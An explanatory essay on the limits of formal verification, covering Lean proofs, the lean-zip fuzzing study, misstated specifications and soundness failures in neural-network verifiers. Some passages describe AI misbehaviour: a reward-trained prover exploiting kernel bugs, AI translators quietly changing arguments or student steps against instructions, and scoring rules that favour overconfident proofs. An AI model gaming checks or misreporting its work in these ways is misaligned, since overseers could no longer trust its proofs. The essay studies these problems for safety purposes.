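Suppose a proof of a billion symbols shows that an image classifier with a million weights gives the right label to every image in some set. Running the classifier on one image takes about a million multiplications and as many additions. If T needs 500 symbols for each operation, it can prove that a particular image gets the wrong label in about a billion symbols. If an image in the set were mislabelled, the two proofs together would give a contradiction of about two billion symbols.

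The user needs only bounded consistency, Con_*m*(T), for an *m* a little above two billion. Nonstandard models cause no trouble, because they agree with the ordinary numbers on every such statement. T could even be inconsistent, if its shortest contradiction had, say, 10^100 symbols. The billion-symbol proof could then be wrong only about an image whose test took nearly 10^100 symbols to write out, and writing out a test for this classifier never takes more than about a billion.

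The argument doesn't cover claims that something will eventually happen, because a consistent theory can prove false claims of this kind. For example, if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it remains consistent when "PA is inconsistent" is added as an axiom. The resulting theory proves that a program searching PA for a contradiction will halt, which is false. An engineer who wants a guarantee that a server replies should therefore ask for a proof that it replies within, say, a million steps, because a computer can test that for any given request.

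The derivation also assumes that the software applies T's rules correctly and that the proved sentence means what the user thinks it means. The failures people have found so far come from errors in the software or misunderstandings of the sentence, not from the axioms.

### Ordinary proofs and rewarded proofs

Mathlib's nearly 300,000 theorems are only weak evidence that Lean's kernel has no rare bugs. If a bug affects one ordinary proof in ten million, the chance that 300,000 proofs all miss it is (1 − 10^−7)^300,000, or about 97%. The proofs therefore had only about a 3% chance of exposing the bug, and their clean record multiplies the odds that no such bug exists by just 1.03.

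Developers can train an AI model to write proofs by rewarding it whenever the kernel accepts one. The model may then try strange definitions that no mathematician would write. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting a bug in the kernel. The chance that none of 100,000 attempts exploits it is about 1 in 22,000. Each attempt that does exploit it earns a reward, which makes similar attempts more common.

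For someone reading the accepted proofs, the important comparison is between how often the model uses the exploit and how often it succeeds without it. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers for three kinds of theorem, before any reward has made the exploit more common.

| Theorem | Chance of an honest proof per attempt | Chance of an exploit per attempt | Share of accepted proofs that are faulty |
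|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% |
| Very hard | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| False | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 100% |

A clean record on theorems that people can prove therefore gives little reassurance about theorems at the edge of a model's ability, for which readers most need the kernel. As with Demski's manipulator, the problem comes from how the proofs were selected.

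One exploit in 10,000 attempts may be far too high an estimate for a kernel that people have just searched hard for bugs. Breitner reported that no agent had exploited a Lean bug unprompted, which is also evidence that the kernel is reliable, though mainly for the kinds of theorem that agents had attempted by then.

### A verified program that still crashed

The compression library lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib, provides some good evidence about what can fail besides the kernel. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI converted zlib from C to Lean, passed the test suite and then proved the new code correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that left all data unchanged would satisfy that theorem too, so it matters that lean-zip's proofs also cover the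 compression method.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan used Claude to test lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered or random files and watching for crashes. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation because Claude might give up early if it knew the code was verified. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times, and Claude also wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib.

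The search found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere. One was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had verified. If a 156-byte archive gives the size of its contents as several exabytes, the program tries to reserve that much memory and crashes. The ordinary unzip program first checks the stated size against the size of the file.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. A 64-bit computer counts up to 2^64 − 1 and then starts again from 0, so for the largest values of *n* the runtime reserved only a few bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

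Only about 24 of the 2^64 possible sizes trigger the second fault. If every run had tried one size at random, the whole search would have had about one chance in seven billion of finding one. People who look for vulnerabilities try extreme values on purpose, so the number of runs is a poor guide to how thorough a search was.

The two finds make the clean result for the verified code more informative, because they show that this search could detect such faults. The theorems don't fully explain that result, though. Claude, which had no information about them, attributed the lack of memory errors to Lean's type system. Gopinathan compares the outcome with a 2011 test of CompCert, a C compiler. That test found bugs in the unverified part of the compiler but none in the optimisation passes its developers had verified.

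### Whether the theorem is the right one

A specification can be wrong, so Kevin Buzzard, who writes the blog Xena, begins his tests for AI-written Lean code by asking whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper.

Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though a sound kernel would reject any proof of it.

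In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper.

Buzzard also tests the code by compiling it. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. He also runs AI-written code in a sandbox, since it could in theory delete his files.

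Checking a statement can be a large job in itself. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it.

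That evidence works because most mistakes in the list would make the theorem false. If someone had defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list. The evidence doesn't rule out mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple" that leaves out the awkward groups. There is also no such evidence for the Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, which depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, because nobody has proved the conjecture.

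*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found two kinds of mistake in a standard set of problems for testing AI provers. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as written, because of slips such as missing brackets. Others were easier than the originals, for instance because they covered only non-negative numbers. Repeated failure on an impossible problem may lead someone to recheck its statement, but success on a problem that is too easy gives no reason to do so.

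An AI translator can also correct an argument without disclosing the change. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, using the incorrect factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked ChatGPT-6 to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the result, but this was no evidence that the proof they had submitted was valid.

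Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in serious work too. OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, proves that solutions can break down in finite time. One lemma controls *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct, but they object to treating it as a check of the written proof. The mismatch matters to someone who wants to reuse the lemma, though not to someone who only wants to know whether solutions can break down.

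They also argue that no program can translate mathematical texts faithfully in general, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem. This doesn't rule out faithful translations of particular texts, just as people regularly prove that particular programs halt even though the general problem is unsolvable. Finding out how often real translators make mistakes requires measurement.

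*LeanSide* (2026) provides such a measurement for a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The faulty step didn't compile in Lean, so the system kept revising it until the slip was gone, although it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

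Suppose Lean accepts all the correct steps and the 22 misrepresented incorrect ones, and rejects the other 95 incorrect steps. The check then has a detection probability of 95/117, or 81%. It reduces the share of wrong steps from about 10% to about 2% of those accepted. That is a useful improvement, but someone who considered only Lean's kernel would expect an error rate close to zero.

### Neural networks and rounding errors

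Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a neural network mislabel it. A neural-network verifier takes a network, an image and a limit on how far each pixel may change, and tries to prove that no allowed change alters the label. Many verifiers work through the network layer by layer, calculating a range that must contain each unit's output. If the right label has the highest score even in the worst case within these ranges, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases.

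Many early verifiers treated computer arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took an image that a verifier called MIPVerify had certified and dimmed it until the verifier only just certified it. They then used the verifier to find the allowed change that came closest to altering the label, and made random adjustments of at most two parts in ten million until rounding errors changed the network's label. This produced an image that the verifier had ruled out. Random testing would have been very unlikely to find it, because exact and rounded arithmetic give different labels only in a very thin region.

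Later verifiers allowed for rounding, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that they could still be wrong about deployed networks. These verifiers correctly bound the exact result, but a deployed network can calculate a different one. For example, in standard double-precision arithmetic, (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 comes to 0, but reordering it as (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such differences to detect what kind of machine they are running on, and that misbehave only on particular kinds. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks.

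This is another proof about the wrong thing. In the derivation above, "the test" must be the calculation the deployed program performs, including its rounding. Accidental rounding errors matter only for images very close to a change of label, but an attacker who designs the network can make the difference between the verified calculation and the deployed one as large as they like.

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, changed its rules on counterexamples in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier rules tolerated small violations of a property's limits. One tool could therefore prove a property while another offered a counterexample that narrowly failed the exact conditions, and both could count as correct. Under the new rules, a counterexample can refute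 another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions exactly in one fixed software environment. The organisers admit that borderline cases may still be judged differently in another environment.

### Counterexamples planted on purpose

Nobody knows the right answer to most competition problems in advance, so a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every property in one set of problems, and no participant could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

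Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with planted counterexamples for *SoundnessBench*. For each counterexample, they chose a point near the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to mislabel it by a small margin. They also trained the network to resist the usual attacks everywhere else, so that the planted point would be hard to find. They then attacked each network much harder, with up to 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the planted points that these attacks failed to find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks.

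Any tool that reports a proof of one of these properties must have a bug. Three of the verifiers tested did so. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each in one of its two modes, reported proofs of all nine properties. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs of 29 of 30 properties on three other networks.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT relied on the same library for their calculations, so their agreement was no evidence that they were right. The library was written as if the windows in a certain kind of layer never overlap, and it gave wrong bounds when they did. Its developers fixed the mistake after seeing the test cases.

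*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every problem in that year's version of the benchmark had a counterexample. A team that knew this could have avoided errors on the benchmark by never claiming a proof. In 2026 the benchmark had 60 problems. Five tools each proved 14 of them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of the others.

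| Tool | Counterexamples found | Properties proved | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

(An incorrect answer can be a false proof or a missing or invalid counterexample. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed the benchmark, so its own result may be flattering.)

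These figures are direct estimates of detection probability, which nobody has for ZFC. Vibecheck found about 39 in 45, or 87%, so if it searches a similar network and finds nothing, the odds that the network is safe rise by a factor of about 7.5. PyRAT found 7 in 45, so the factor is only about 1.2. A failed search by SuperSimple, which uses a standard attack before trying a simple proof, would raise the odds by almost nothing.

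But SuperSimple's result also shows that such an estimate may apply poorly to other problems. Another benchmark in the competition, safeNLP, tests networks that classify sentences. SuperSimple found counterexamples for all 662 of the safeNLP problems that have them. The same kind of search therefore had a detection probability of about 1 on counterexamples that arose naturally and about 0 on ones that someone had hidden from it. To use either figure for a new network, we would need to know which kind of counterexample it is likely to have.

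Researchers could use a similar method to estimate how well agents find bugs in proof assistants, by planting bugs in copies of a kernel and counting how many the agents find. The estimate would have the same weakness, because real bugs may be harder to find than planted ones.

One competitor, SobolBox, samples a network's inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if none of them violates it. Its developer calls such reports "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026, 204 of these reports counted as correct, while the organisers marked two of SobolBox's other answers as incorrect. Nearly all of the 204 concerned networks with two to five inputs, where a sample can cover the possibilities fairly well. These results provide much less evidence about networks that take images with thousands of pixels.

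The scoring rules can also encourage overconfidence. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so if every error were detected, a team would raise its expected score by claiming a proof only when it was more than 15/16 sure the proof was correct. But a false proof that nobody refutes counts as correct. If other tools expose only one false proof in ten, the threshold falls to 3/8. An AI system trained on such a score would have the same incentive.

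Vibecheck, which finished second overall, was itself written by AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made it with Claude Code over two months. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it, and it got every answer right on another benchmark, built from 100 logic puzzles with known answers. However, a problem may not test the part of a tool that produces proofs if the tool finds the counterexample first. The hidden counterexamples in the table could therefore include as few as six real tests of Vibecheck's proofs. A fault that produced a false proof in one in ten such cases would have a 53% chance of escaping six tests.

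Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each verifier to output a proof when it reports that no counterexample exists. A separate, smaller program could then check the proof, as Lean's kernel does. Users would have to trust that program instead of every shortcut in the verifier, though the question of rounding would remain.

### How far to rely on proofs about AI

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) argues that proof assistants let people oversee AI systems whose work is too long to read. A kernel checks the long proof, and a person checks only that the short statement is the one they meant. Miranda accepts that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, but thinks that checking that a statement was translated correctly takes far less work than checking a proof.

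Fermat's Last Theorem fits this description well. The Hodge conjecture, with its 10,000 lines of definitions, fits it less well, though people can check definitions once and reuse them, as they do with Mathlib. Miranda also expects that people could in principle formalise most of what they care about, including love. That is much harder to accept, because there is no agreed informal definition of love to compare the formal one with.

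Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a testing library that about a million developers use, raises several objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One is that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and that proofs that treat its rounded numbers as real numbers are irrelevant to how it behaves.

The competition results support this objection for large models. The biggest network in the table of benchmarks has 138 million weights, and most are far smaller. Verification already works well for small networks. One benchmark has 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with about 13,000 weights. Three tools settled all 186 questions about whether a property holds for these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question, and agreed that the property fails in 47 cases.

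Hatfield-Dodds also criticises plans to prove that an AI system is safe according to a formal model of the world. Such a proof doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. One proposal would require proof that the DNA made by synthesis machines is safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds compares to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A defender could answer that critics can at least look for mistakes in a written model, but failing to find any in a model of biology would be weak evidence that it is correct, since so much of biology is still unknown.

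A more modest plan is to verify the ordinary software around the neural network, such as encryption, remote login and the sandboxes in which AI agents run. This avoids the problem of size and would make it harder for an AI system to escape or attack other computers. Its supporters treat it as one layer of defence among several, because a proof about code doesn't cover faults in the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring ones change. The faults in the lean-zip test were in the code next to the verified part, which suggests that unverified code will be another source of faults.

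Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software and wants formal verification to be part of a wider portfolio, but objects to offering it as a substitute for work on the safety of general AI systems. Machine learning will still be better than explicit software at many tasks, so people will keep using it. Even a system that only answers questions becomes an agent once someone repeatedly asks it which action to take and carries out the answer. A verified interface could block any action that lacked a proof of safety, but someone would first have to write down which actions are safe.
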